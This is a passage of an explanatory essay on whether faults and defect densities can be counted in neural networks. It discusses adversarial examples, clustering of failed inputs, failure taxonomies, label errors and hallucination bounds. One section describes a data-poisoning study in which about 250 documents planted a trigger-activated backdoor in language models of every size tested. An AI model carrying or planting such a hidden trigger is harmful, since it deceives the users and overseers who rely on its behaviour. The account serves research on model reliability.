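It is harder to decide whether adversarial examples reveal faults in a network. These are inputs that someone has altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that the network gives a wrong answer. A classifier seems to have a bug if it recognises a dog but calls it a cat after a few invisible changes to the pixels.

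Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the classifier may be responding to something real. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] > 0,

meaning that on average it points towards the right label. It is robust if it still does so after the most damaging change δ that the attacker may make:

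E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

Ordinary training reinforces features that help predict the label, whether or not they are robust. If a faint texture helps, the network will learn to use it, and an attacker who alters the texture can change the network's answer.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training image, they picked a class at random and altered the pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier put the image in that class. They then gave the image that class as its label. A photograph of a dog might be labeled "cat", for example, although people still saw a dog. They trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. It classified 63.3% of them correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a classifier trained normally.

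Some of that accuracy might come from visible features that had leaked into the alterations. A stricter version of the experiment gave all the images of one class the same wrong label, so anything the new classifier learned from their visible features would mislead it on the test. It still classified 43.7% of the test images correctly, so the invisible alterations must have contained patterns that also predict the label in ordinary photographs.

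On this account, the classifier does what it was trained to do. Its specification lacks a requirement to ignore whatever people cannot see, and Avižienis and colleagues would class that omission as a specification fault. Developers can add the requirement through adversarial training, which lowers the loss on the worst permitted alteration of each image instead of the image itself.

Preetum Nakkiran replied in the same year with *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, which constructs adversarial examples that fool one network but not others trained in the same way. A classifier trained on these examples, with their wrong labels, does not learn to recognise ordinary photographs, so the alterations contain nothing that predicts the label. Ilyas and colleagues accept this result and maintain only that useful but fragile features are one source of adversarial examples, and that the problem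 will persist as long as networks rely on such features.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) reproduced both results and then measured how common each kind is. They trained four copies of the attacked network that differed only in their random starting weights. If an alteration also changes the copies' answers, it has probably affected a feature that all the networks learned from the data. If the copies' answers hardly change, the attack has found a weakness specific to one set of weights, which they call an adversarial bug. They score the change in the copies on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means a change as large as the usual difference between ordinary images of the two classes.

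The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers that scored below 0.1. The right-hand column is for sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method for finding weights whose loss stays low even if they shift a little.

| Largest change to a pixel (in steps of 1/255) | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
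| 5 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Weak attacks on the ordinary classifier mostly exploit blind spots, while strong attacks almost always exploit features. Sharpness-aware minimisation removes many of the blind spots but leaves the features as easy to manipulate as before, which suggests the two weaknesses have different causes.

So both sides were right about some adversarial examples, and the blind spots do look like bugs. A copy of the network trained from other starting weights does not share them, though it presumably has its own. But it is doubtful that anyone could count them. Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds of adversarial example lie on a continuous spectrum, so the share of bugs depends on the cut-off. For attacks of strength 3 on the ordinary classifier, the share is 39.6% with a cut-off of 0.1, but only 14.3% with a cut-off of 0.01. Sharpness-aware minimisation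 also works without locating any of the bugs, by changing how the whole network learns rather than correcting one line as a programmer would.

Removing fragile features from the training data does not reliably remove them from the network. Ilyas and colleagues had built a training set meant to contain only robust features. Crawford and colleagues made their own version and trained a classifier on it in the ordinary way. Under attack, it classified 2.0% of images correctly, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained classifier. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) had taken a similar gap as a sign that robust features are not enough. But Crawford and colleagues found that most of the successful attacks still worked through fragile features, which the network had learned again from the supposedly clean images.

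Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be a major cause of adversarial examples, or even the main one. A network in superposition represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap and can interfere with one another. In toy models, Gorton and Lewis could control robustness by changing the amount of superposition, and adversarial training changed the superposition. Adversarial training also changed superposition in ResNet18, an image classifier. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also links attacks to this interference. If this is the main cause, the weakness may not lie in any particular weight, because it comes from fitting so many features into so few neurons.

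### Wrong weights, with and without a design

No one specifies what value a given weight should have. Some tools rank neurons by how strongly their activity correlates with wrong answers, much as debugging tools rank lines of code, but a high rank does not show what the right weights would be. Weights may therefore seem to be the wrong kind of thing to contain faults.

A thought experiment suggests otherwise. Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots. Suppose we want a program that reports, at each position in a string of letters, what fraction of the letters up to and including that position are x. For the string "xax", the answer at the third position should be 2/3. The program selects the letters to count with the comparison `position <= current`. If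 the programmer types `<` instead of `<=`, the program leaves out the current letter and answers 1/2.

In the compiled network, the comparison becomes a table of weights that determines which positions contribute to each answer. In simplified form, with 1 for a position that contributes and 0 for one that does not, the tables for a three-letter string are these:

| Current position | Correct program (positions 1, 2, 3) | Faulty program (positions 1, 2, 3) |
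|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

The tables differ only in the three entries where a position is paired with itself. Changing those three weights corrects the program without altering the rest of the network. This is the same kind of fault as the payroll fault, except that it is in the weights. We can find it because someone wrote a design and we know which weights implement each part of it. A network whose weights come from training has no such design.

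Stephen Wolfram's *Towards a Theory of Bugs* (2026) shows that a program can have bugs even if nobody designed it. Wolfram studied Turing machines, simple model computers in which a head reads and writes symbols along a tape by following a fixed table of rules. He searched all possible machines of a given size, rather than designing one, for those that seem to add 1 to a number. One of them is right for every number up to 6 but turns 7 into 9. It fails on every number whose binary form ends in 111, such as 7, 15 and 23, because the head writes wrong digits on its way back along the tape. A slightly larger machine is right for every number up to 62 but turns 63 into 72.

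These are systematic errors with a known mechanism, so a behaviour can be wrong without anyone having written it, but only relative to a specification. Wolfram notes that a machine judged only by its own rules can never have a bug, since it always follows them. The machine that turns 7 into 9 is wrong only because Wolfram wanted it to compute n + 1.

A design lets us tell which part is wrong. In the payroll program, we know from the programmer's intention that there is one fault, in the comparison. The faulty machine has three states and two symbols, so its table has six rules, and nobody meant any of them to be different. Wolfram found 8,934 machines of the same size that add 1 correctly, and turning the faulty machine into any of them would stop the failures. We could choose the one that differs in the fewest rules, but the number of "faults" would then depend on the repair we chose.

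Wolfram expects trained networks to resemble his machines. He thinks training puts together pieces of computation that meet the objective but don't form a mechanism people can understand, so unexpected behaviour is always possible. He argues this by analogy and has not tested it on networks. A program that nobody wrote can still be reliable. Seventeen two-state machines add 1 correctly, and Wolfram could generate formal proofs that they do so for every number. Such proofs require a specification as exact as n + 1, and developers have no such specification for most of what they want a chatbot to do.

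## Counting distinct causes by grouping failed inputs

Even if nobody can point to a fault in the weights, a tester can work backwards from the failures. The tester collects the inputs that a network gets wrong, sorts similar ones into failure groups, and assumes that each group has a single cause. The number of groups then serves as the number of faults.

The most developed version of this idea comes from Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021). In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, they wanted to compare ways of choosing test images for classifiers. Scoring a test set by its number of failures seemed misleading to them, because a tester learns little more from a hundred near-identical failures than from one. They needed to count distinct causes, and offered the number of groups of failed inputs as an approximation.

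### From failed images to a count

The method has five steps:

1. Run the trained network on its training images and its test images, and keep every image it misclassifies.
2. Describe each of these images with 512 numbers taken from VGG-16, an image classifier trained on a large general collection of photographs. Add two more numbers, for the correct class and the class the network chose.
3. Compress these 514 numbers into far fewer with UMAP, a technique that tries to keep similar images close together.
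4. Look for regions where the images lie densely, using an algorithm called HDBSCAN. Each dense region is a group. Images that lie outside all of them count as noise, and the method drops them.
5. Count the groups.

VGG-16 is a separate network from the one under test. The groups therefore depend on how VGG-16 represents the images, and on each image's correct class and the class the tested network assigned to it. The tested network's weights affect the groups only through its outputs.

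Aghababaeyan and colleagues applied the method to six pairs of dataset and network:

| Images | Network | Failed images | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | LeNet-5 | 9,270 | 85 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | LeNet-1 | 11,296 | 137 |
| Clothes (Fashion-MNIST) | LeNet-4 | 6,793 | 141 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 12-layer network | 2,880 | 187 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | ResNet20 | 3,575 | 177 |
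| House numbers (SVHN) | LeNet-5 | 3,160 | 147 |

The network with the fewest failures has the most groups. Its failures may have more varied causes. But photographs of animals and vehicles also vary more than handwritten digits do, so any method that sorts images by appearance might find more groups among them.

The count also depends on settings, such as the smallest number of images that can form a group and how tightly UMAP packs similar images. For each pair, Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried more than 500 combinations and kept the one that scored best on two measures of how compact and well separated the groups are. They also looked at charts of the features within groups to check that the images had something in common. These checks favour tidy groups, which need not each correspond to one cause.

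Because the method drops isolated failures, its inventors regard the count as a minimum. They consider this omission acceptable because testers care most about the causes of frequent failures. It is a serious problem for a fault count, however, because most of the faults Adams traced in IBM's software rarely caused a failure. A method that can identify a cause only from several similar failures would probably miss most faults of that kind.

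### Do the images in a group share a cause?

To check the groups, the researchers retrained two of the networks. For each of the ten largest groups, they added a random 85% of its images to the original training set, retrained the network and tested it on the remaining 15%. They did this five times per group and averaged the results. They also tested each retrained network on the other groups. Before retraining, accuracy on all these images was zero, since the network had misclassified every one.

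| Network | Accuracy on the rest of the same group (range over ten groups) | Accuracy on other groups (range) |
|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network | 66.64% (55% to 80%) | 27.74% (27.06% to 28.60%) |
| ResNet20 | 69% (56.5% to 78.4%) | 29.80% (28% to 31%) |

Aghababaeyan and colleagues conclude that images in the same group tend to fail because of the same fault, and images in different groups because of different faults. They attribute the gains on other groups to related faults and imperfect grouping.

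Ideally, retraining on images from one group would work like the payroll correction, which fixed every affected payslip and changed no others. Instead, it left about a third of that group's other images wrong and corrected more than a quarter of the images in other groups. The groups' causes may overlap, which would contradict assumption (c), that different faults cause failures on separate inputs. Or retraining may change which images fail regardless of which images are added.

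A control run could separate these explanations by retraining the network in the same way on the original training set alone and counting how many of the old failures disappear. The validation includes no such run, so we don't know how much of the 27.74% or the 66.64% comes from retraining itself.

There are reasons to expect retraining itself to have a large effect. The images are in the groups because one particular set of weights got them wrong, and a different set, even one no better overall, would get some of them right. Also, 41% of the failed images for the 12-layer network and 61% for ResNet20 came from the original training set, which was part of every retraining, so some of the "held-out" images had been in the retraining data. The gain on other groups hardly varied with the group the researchers added, which is what we would expect if most of it came from retraining.

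The gap between about 67% and 28% could reflect a shared cause within each group, but it could also arise without one, because training on more pictures of a certain kind usually helps with similar pictures. The gap therefore shows that the groups are compact, but not that the boundaries between them match the boundaries between causes.

If the method split one cause into two groups, retraining on some inputs from the first group would improve accuracy on the second about as much as on the rest of the first. But for the 12-layer network, the second group is one of 186 other groups. If its accuracy rose to 67% while the others stayed near 28%, average accuracy across the 186 would rise by only 0.2 percentage points. The method could therefore inflate the count by splitting many causes this way, and the test would not reveal it.

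The ten groups tested were also a small share of the 187 and 177 found, and the smaller groups had too few images for the test. Aghababaeyan and colleagues acknowledge that retraining validates their fault counts only indirectly and say there is no direct way to check them.

### Failures with a known cause

Testers can check a grouping method by creating the failures themselves. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, did this with six networks, most of them for cars, including ones that detect where a driver is looking or whether a child is alone on the back seat. They altered images that a network handled correctly until it failed, for example by drawing a mask or sunglasses on a face, or by blurring or darkening the image. They mixed these with ordinary failures and tried 99 combinations of techniques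 for grouping them.

The results depended heavily on the combination. The two measures were purity, the largest share of a group's images that have the same planted cause, and coverage, the share of planted causes that make up at least 90% of some group. A combination close to the 2021 method, with VGG-16, UMAP and a relative of HDBSCAN, reached an average purity of 94.3% and a coverage of 96.7%. Some other combinations had purities below 30%. Even the good combination covered only 85% of the rare causes, compared with 100% of the common ones.

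So grouping can reveal causes that are visible in the images, but neither purity nor coverage measures whether the number of groups is right. If every failed image formed its own group, both would be 100%, and the "fault count" would equal the number of failures. This hardly matters for Attaoui and colleagues' purpose of helping engineers look through failures and recognise dangerous situations, because an engineer who sees three groups of blurred images can treat them as one problem.

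### How later work uses the count

Later studies mostly use the groups to evaluate other methods. *DeepGD* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) uses them to score a method for choosing test images, and notes that the fault estimate is tailored to image data. *TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) predicts, before anyone labels the test images, what share of a network's groups a test set will reveal. It forms the groups from training images alone and lets engineers substitute another way of identifying faults.

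The most recent example is *CAFD* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand, 2026), a method for deciding which images to label first when labelling is expensive. Its score is the number of groups among the chosen images, divided by the number of chosen images or the total number of groups, whichever is smaller. CAFD scored 0.75 when it chose 100 test images from CIFAR-10, so those images came from 75 groups.

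CAFD applies the 2021 code and settings to larger networks. It reports 319 "faults" for a network trained on CIFAR-10 (10 classes), 690 for one trained on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and 5,801 for one trained on ImageNet (1,000 classes). Part of the increase may come from the number of classes, because the method groups failed inputs partly by their correct and predicted classes, and more classes allow far more kinds of confusion. ImageNet also has many more images that can fail.

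Later work has been less cautious. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues define faults as distinct root causes and assume that a test set detects a fault if it includes one image from the corresponding group. A consistent measure may be enough to compare two methods on the same network, even if its units are arbitrary. But dividing 5,801 by the size of the network gives a defect density only if each group is a fault, which the evidence doesn't establish.

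### Kinds of failure in language models

A language model's failures are texts, which researchers usually sort into named categories by hand or with the help of another model. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, ask how the number of categories grows as more failures come in. Across all possible uses of a model, they expect new kinds of failure without end. Within one fixed use, such as reviewing contracts from a single jurisdiction with the same tools and standards, they propose that new kinds turn up ever more slowly. After T failures, the number of kinds seen is at most

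A + σ · ln T,

until the list is complete, where A and σ are constants for that use. With σ = 1.85, the value they use for planning, ten times as many failures add at most about four new kinds.

Large programs behave similarly under Brady and colleagues' k/t law. If each failure reveals one new fault and the failure rate is k/t, the number of faults found grows as k · ln t.

The evidence for language models is much thinner and consists of three published taxonomies. ErrorAtlas has 17 categories for at least 10,000 failures. A taxonomy of coding errors has 8 to 12 categories, and one based on about 300,000 errors in mathematical word problems has 15 to 20. Arbuzov and colleagues set A to zero and divide each number of categories by ln T to get values of σ between 0.87 and 1.85.

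Each taxonomy provides only one point, which many curves could fit. The main alternative is Heaps' law, K · T^b, which describes how the number of different words grows with the length of a text. The exponent b is usually between 0.4 and 0.6. The table extends both rules from 17 kinds after 10,000 failures, with A = 0 in the first and b = 0.5 in the second.

| Failures examined | Kinds under the logarithmic rule | Kinds under Heaps' law |
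|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 | 17 |
| 100,000 | 21 | 54 |
| 1,000,000 | 26 | 170 |

Arbuzov and colleagues call the logarithmic rule a postulate that still needs testing. They propose taking failures from one fixed use, drawing samples of increasing size, and plotting the number of kinds of failure found against sample size.

Even that test would count categories, and someone has to decide how broad they are. In the taxonomy of coding errors, the categories AssertionError and NameError account for 86.35% of failures on one benchmark. Python raises an AssertionError when a check in a test fails, so a program that runs but returns the wrong answer typically falls into that category, whatever the mistake was. A payroll program with a wrong comparison sign and another with a wrong tax rate would both be AssertionErrors.

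A single remedy can also cover several categories. Arbuzov and colleagues point out that letting a model run Python code removes calculation mistakes in arithmetic, unit conversion, counting and work with dates. This remedy gives the model a calculator but doesn't change the weights that led to the wrong sums, so it doesn't show that the four categories share a single fault.

### Whether people agree on the categories

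Counting causes this way assumes that different people, or different models, would sort the same failures in the same way. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) tested this assumption for one small taxonomy. Twelve models attempted mathematical problems in eleven languages, and Claude Sonnet 5, acting as an "inspector", checked each wrong solution for evidence of several kinds of failure. These included "compositional collapse", in which a model notices a necessary part of the problem but later drops or misuses it, and "reasoning drift", in which the first steps are right but a later one introduces an error that spreads.

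Of 1,546 failures, 775 showed evidence of more than one kind of failure, nearly always collapse and drift. The classifier had to give each failure a single label, so it tested for the categories in a fixed order and stopped at the first match. Collapse was the most common label in all twelve models when the classifier tested for it first, and drift was the most common in eleven of them when drift was tested first. Across all possible orders, the share of failures labelled as collapse ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%.

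Some of this overlap comes from very weak models. Among the eight models that solved at least 10% of the problems, 38.7% of failures showed more than one kind. This is still far too many for assumption (c) to hold, if we treat the categories as faults.

Beesetty also asked native speakers to judge 179 of the solutions. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The speakers and the inspector agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer was correct (kappa 0.932), but only slightly more than chance would produce on whether a failure was a collapse (kappa 0.093).

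A second group of native speakers agreed with the first at 0.659, so the category is not hopelessly vague. The inspector's low agreement was mostly due to its instructions. When Beesetty gave the same model the instructions people had received, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the cases where both gave a definite answer. People and models can therefore apply a category fairly consistently if they share a definition and an example. Two studies with differently worded instructions may still report very different failures for the same model.

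Some failures that looked like a flaw shared by all twelve models came from a fault in the specification. In two problems about dogs, the Bengali and Chinese translations omitted the words saying that certain puppies have spots. The translated text supported an answer of 11%, but the answer key said 89%, and all twelve models scored zero on these versions. The inspector labelled 27 of the 32 failures it reviewed there as collapse, compared with 4 and 8 for the two groups of speakers.

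### How much is still unseen

A tester may not need the total number of causes. It may be enough to know how likely the next failure is to be of a kind that nobody has seen yet. The statistician I. J. Good published an estimate of this and credited it to Alan Turing. If n observations include s kinds that have appeared exactly once, then

chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ s/n.

Suppose a tester has sorted 20 failures into seven kinds, which occurred 8, 5, 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1 times. Four kinds occurred once, so the estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is 4/20, or 20%. This works because, if the 20 failures had arrived in a random order, the last one would have been new only if its kind occurred once, which is true of four of the 20.

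The argument also shows which way the estimate errs. Strictly speaking, it gives the chance that the 20th failure was new, and the chance for the 21st is on average a little lower. If kind i has probability pᵢ, the expected value of s/n is

Σ pᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1),

while the expected probability of all the kinds still unseen after n observations is

Σ pᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)^n.

Each term of the second sum is smaller by a factor of 1 − pᵢ, so s/n is too high on average.

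*Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, July 2026) proposes using this estimate when deciding whether to release a program. Each observation is one user's encounter with the program during a trial, and each defect is a kind. If 1,000 conversations with a chatbot produce the 20 failures above, we can count the 980 conversations without failure as one more kind. The estimated chance that the next conversation leads to a new kind of failure is then 4/1,000, or 0.4%. Nobody has to estimate the number of faults or write down the operational profile, which users supply by using the program.

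The "upper bound" holds on average but not in every trial. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas simulated a program with 20 equally common bugs. After 25 encounters, s/n averaged 29.3% and the true chance of meeting an unseen bug averaged 27.7%, but s/n was at least as high as the true chance in only 53% of trials. That rose to 89% of trials after 100 encounters.

The data must also record how many users encountered each defect. An ordinary bug list merges duplicate reports, so every bug appears once and s/n is 1, no matter how thoroughly people have tested the program. The estimate applies only to the version that people tried. Correcting one fault can expose another, such as the wrong overtime calculation that the payroll program's crash had hidden, so the corrected program needs a new trial. A retrained network also needs a new trial, because retraining can change its answers to inputs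 unrelated to the correction.

For networks, the bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as the same kind. Here are the 20 failures again, sorted more coarsely and more finely:

| Sorting | Times each kind occurred | Kinds | Kinds seen once | s/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 9, 7, 4 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| As above | 8, 5, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 7 | 4 | 20% |
| Fine | 4, 3, 2, 2, and nine kinds once each | 13 | 9 | 45% |
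| Every failure separate | 20 kinds once each | 20 | 20 | 100% |

Each estimate is reasonable for its own meaning of "new". With written code, we can settle which meaning is useful by making a repair, because failures belong together if correcting the same line stops them. The 2021 retraining experiment was an attempt at such a test for a network, but it lacked the control needed to identify which failures a correction had stopped.

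This estimate doesn't work on the 2021 groups as they stand because the grouping method drops isolated images, which are the most likely to be the only example of their kind. If each dropped test image were its own kind, the dropped images would make up 3% to 9% of the test failures in the six pairs, and the chance of seeing a new kind would be at least that high.

The same estimate can be used to check the logarithmic rule for language models. If the number of kinds grows as σ · ln T, the chance that the next failure is a new kind is the slope of that curve, σ/T. The estimate puts this chance at s/T, so s = σ, and a taxonomy with σ = 1.85 should contain about two kinds seen exactly once, however many failures went into it. Under Heaps' law, s is b times the number of kinds, or between 7 and 10 for a taxonomy with 17 kinds. To tell which rule fits better, researchers would need the labels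 from before anyone merged rare kinds into broader ones or into "other".

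## What to divide by: lines, parameters or training data

To calculate a defect density, we divide a reliable count of faults by a measure of the system's size. The number of faults should be roughly proportional to that measure, so that a system twice as large has about twice as many. The measure should also be hard to inflate, because otherwise anyone could lower the density without improving the system.

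Lines of code only roughly meet these requirements. Length predicted the number of faults reasonably well in the study that Fenton and Neil describe, but a programmer can spread one statement over three lines. If teams agree on a standard layout and leave blank lines out of the count, making a program longer takes real work.

### Parameters

The obvious replacement for lines of code is the number of parameters. We can test it with the failure groups that Aghababaeyan and colleagues formed from similar misclassified images. Two of their networks use the same design, LeNet-5, an early image classifier. One was trained to recognise handwritten digits and the other house numbers. In its textbook form, LeNet-5 has about 62,000 parameters for colour images and 300 fewer for grey ones. The two networks also had similar test accuracy, at 87.85% for digits and 88% for house numbers.

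The digit network had 85 failure groups, or 1.4 "faults" per thousand parameters, and the house-number network had 147, or 2.4 per thousand. The number of parameters doesn't explain this difference in density. The house-number network had the higher density but only a third as many failed images. It had almost memorised its training set, failing on 151 of 73,257 training images, while the digit network failed on 8,055 of 60,000.

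LeNet-1, an older and simpler design, has less than a tenth as many parameters as LeNet-5. If faults grew in proportion to parameters, LeNet-1 would have had fewer than nine groups on the same digits. It had 137, and its accuracy was lower, at 84.5%.

Two networks are not much evidence, but larger networks usually fail less on a given task, whereas a longer program for the same task usually has more faults. OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) says that spelling mistakes and mismatched parentheses disappear as models grow. There are exceptions. For example, a small model with no ability in Māori can simply answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model with a little ability has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

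Parameters are also easy to inflate. Suppose a neuron produces the value h, and the next layer multiplies it by a weight w. We can replace the neuron with two copies that have the same incoming weights, so that both produce h, and give each copy half the outgoing weight:

(w/2) · h + (w/2) · h = w · h.

With h = 3 and w = 0.8, the original neuron contributes 2.4 and each copy contributes 1.2. The network's outputs stay the same for every input, so its failures do too. If we duplicate every neuron in two neighbouring layers this way, the number of connections between them quadruples, and the defect density measured over those connections falls by three-quarters.

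Merging the copies removes the extra parameters and restores the old density without changing any answers. Trained networks rarely contain exact copies, but developers often prune them and can remove weights that contribute little with only a small loss of accuracy. A programmer can also pad a program, for example by pasting in a second copy of a function, but a reviewer can recognise the copy as redundant. There is no comparable way to tell how many parameters a network's behaviour needs.

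### Errors in the data

Karpathy's 200 lines of code produce a different network when the training documents change, so one could argue that the data are the real source text. We would then count errors per thousand training examples.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated the rate of label errors in ten widely used datasets. They trained a model on each dataset and used its predictions to flag labels that looked wrong. Five online workers then examined each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where only a sample was examined. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, the workers confirmed that about half of the flagged labels were errors.

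| Dataset | Contents | Label errors per 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 5.4 |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 10.9 |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 13.5 |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs of objects | 15.4 |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 29.0 |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 39.0 |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 58.3 |
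| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 58.5 |
| QuickDraw | Quick sketches | 101.2 |

The average is 33 wrong labels per thousand examples, which Northcutt and colleagues treat as a minimum because nobody checked the examples that the model did not flag. This is close to Cobb and Mills's figure of 10 to 30 fixes per thousand lines of new code. But the similarity means little unless a wrong label affects a network in roughly the way a wrong line affects a program.

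Most of these figures also describe test sets, not training data. A wrong test label is a fault in the specification, since it makes a correct answer count as a failure. Aghababaeyan and colleagues assumed all their images had correct labels, but Northcutt and colleagues found 15 label errors in the 10,000 MNIST test images and 54 in the CIFAR-10 test set. These errors are too few to matter much for networks that failed on more than a thousand test images each, but they would matter for a network that failed on only a hundred.

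Many of the errors don't have a clear correction either. Of the 2,916 in ImageNet, the workers agreed on the model's suggested label for 1,428. They thought both labels applied for 597 and neither for 293, and they reached no majority for 598. Anyone counting faults in the data has to decide whether to include photographs with two reasonable labels.

The same density of label errors can do more harm in one network than in another. The errors that Northcutt and colleagues found were mostly systematic. On the mislabelled images, larger networks agreed with the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and with the corrected labels less often. ResNet-50 normally beats the smaller ResNet-18 on ImageNet, but if the share of mislabelled images rose by 6%, ResNet-18 would be ahead on corrected labels. These findings give reason to doubt the conclusion of some earlier researchers that errors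 in training labels were not a major concern, which they drew partly because deep networks seemed to tolerate them.

### A constant number of bad documents

An experiment with deliberately corrupted data suggests that adding clean documents does not always make a network safer, although it should if errors per document were the right measure. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, run by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more text. They then added a fixed number of documents meant to plant a Trojan, an unwanted behaviour that only a certain trigger activates.

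About 250 documents were enough to plant the behaviour at every model size tested. They made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Their share was about 22 times smaller in the largest model's data, yet the planted behaviour was just as strong. Souly and colleagues also planted behaviours during a later stage of training, where a hundredfold increase in clean data similarly made little difference.

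A longer program usually has more faults, but here the largest model had one planted behaviour, the same as the smallest, although it was trained on over 20 times as much text. It is also unclear how many faults to count. The 250 documents together produced one behaviour, and a smaller number did not produce it, so we can't assign each document a share of the harm.

Ordinary errors may behave differently. Clean text doesn't contradict a trigger that never occurs in it, but many documents contradict a wrong date for a famous battle. Souly and colleagues also tested only a few simple behaviours and did not establish whether they would survive the full training that turns a model into a chatbot. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of them. The harm a bad document does therefore depends on what the other documents contain and when the model is trained on them, and a count per document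 includes neither.

### Facts that appear only once

The closest thing to a law linking training data to errors is a result about hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a language model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a model's error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once, even if the training data contains no errors.

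Take birthdays. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training data concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. By the Good–Turing estimate, there is then about a 20% chance that the next question will concern somebody whose birthday the data do not contain. Nothing else in the data gives it away, so if the model names a date, it will be right about once in 365 times. Even with a perfect memory for everything in the data, the model will be wrong on about

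20% × 364/365 ≈ 19.9%

of questions.

The proof requires several conditions:

- The facts are arbitrary. No pattern connects them, so a model cannot work out one from the others as it can with sums or spelling.
- The questions follow the same distribution as the facts in the training data.
- The training data contain no false statements, and there is only one way to word each fact. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these conditions fail.
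- The model is calibrated, at least in a weak sense. Take all the answers to which the model gives more than a certain probability. The share of the model's own answers that fall in this set should match the share of real answers that do. The difference between the two shares is δ. It tends to be small after the first stage of training, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would lower the loss.

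Let n be the number of training examples, s the number of facts that appear exactly once, and E the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s/n − 2/E − (35 + 6 · ln n)/√n − δ.

For 100 million birthday statements, of which 20 million concern a person who appears only once, s/n is 0.2. With 364 wrong dates for each person, the second term is about 0.005 and the third about 0.015, so a calibrated model has an error rate of at least 18%. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20.1%, so the lowest possible rate is between those two figures. With only a million statements and the same share about people who appear once, the lower bound drops to 7.7% because the third term is much larger.

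The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. If the other 80 million statements concern five million better-known people, then four out of five people in the data appear only once.

An earlier version of the bound, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not cover questions or the answer "I don't know". Miao and Kearns tested that version in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), using models small enough to train thousands of times. As the share of facts seen only once in training rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. They found no fixed conversion rate between the two that held across different kinds of model and data.

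They also changed the error rate without changing the share of facts seen only once. They trained a small language model on invented biographies, with that share at 27.65%, and repeated 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training. False statements fell by about 40%, because the model became overconfident about the repeated examples and produced doubtful ones less often. In two models with a different design, late repetition increased false statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8% to 10%.

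The once-seen share is not a defect density, even where the bound holds, because every statement it counts is true. There is nothing in the data to correct, and the model's errors concern people who are missing from it. The same share can also predict something desirable. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA with given effects, and checked the proposals against results published after the models' knowledge cutoff. The more once-seen facts the training data contained, the more correct new proposals the models made.

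To explain this, Uzunoglu and colleagues drop the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. In science, existing knowledge makes some more plausible than others. If half the plausible statements are true, a model that proposes them will make about one discovery for every hallucination. A developer who reduced the share of once-seen facts to prevent hallucinations might lose the discoveries too.

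### When the model can decline to answer

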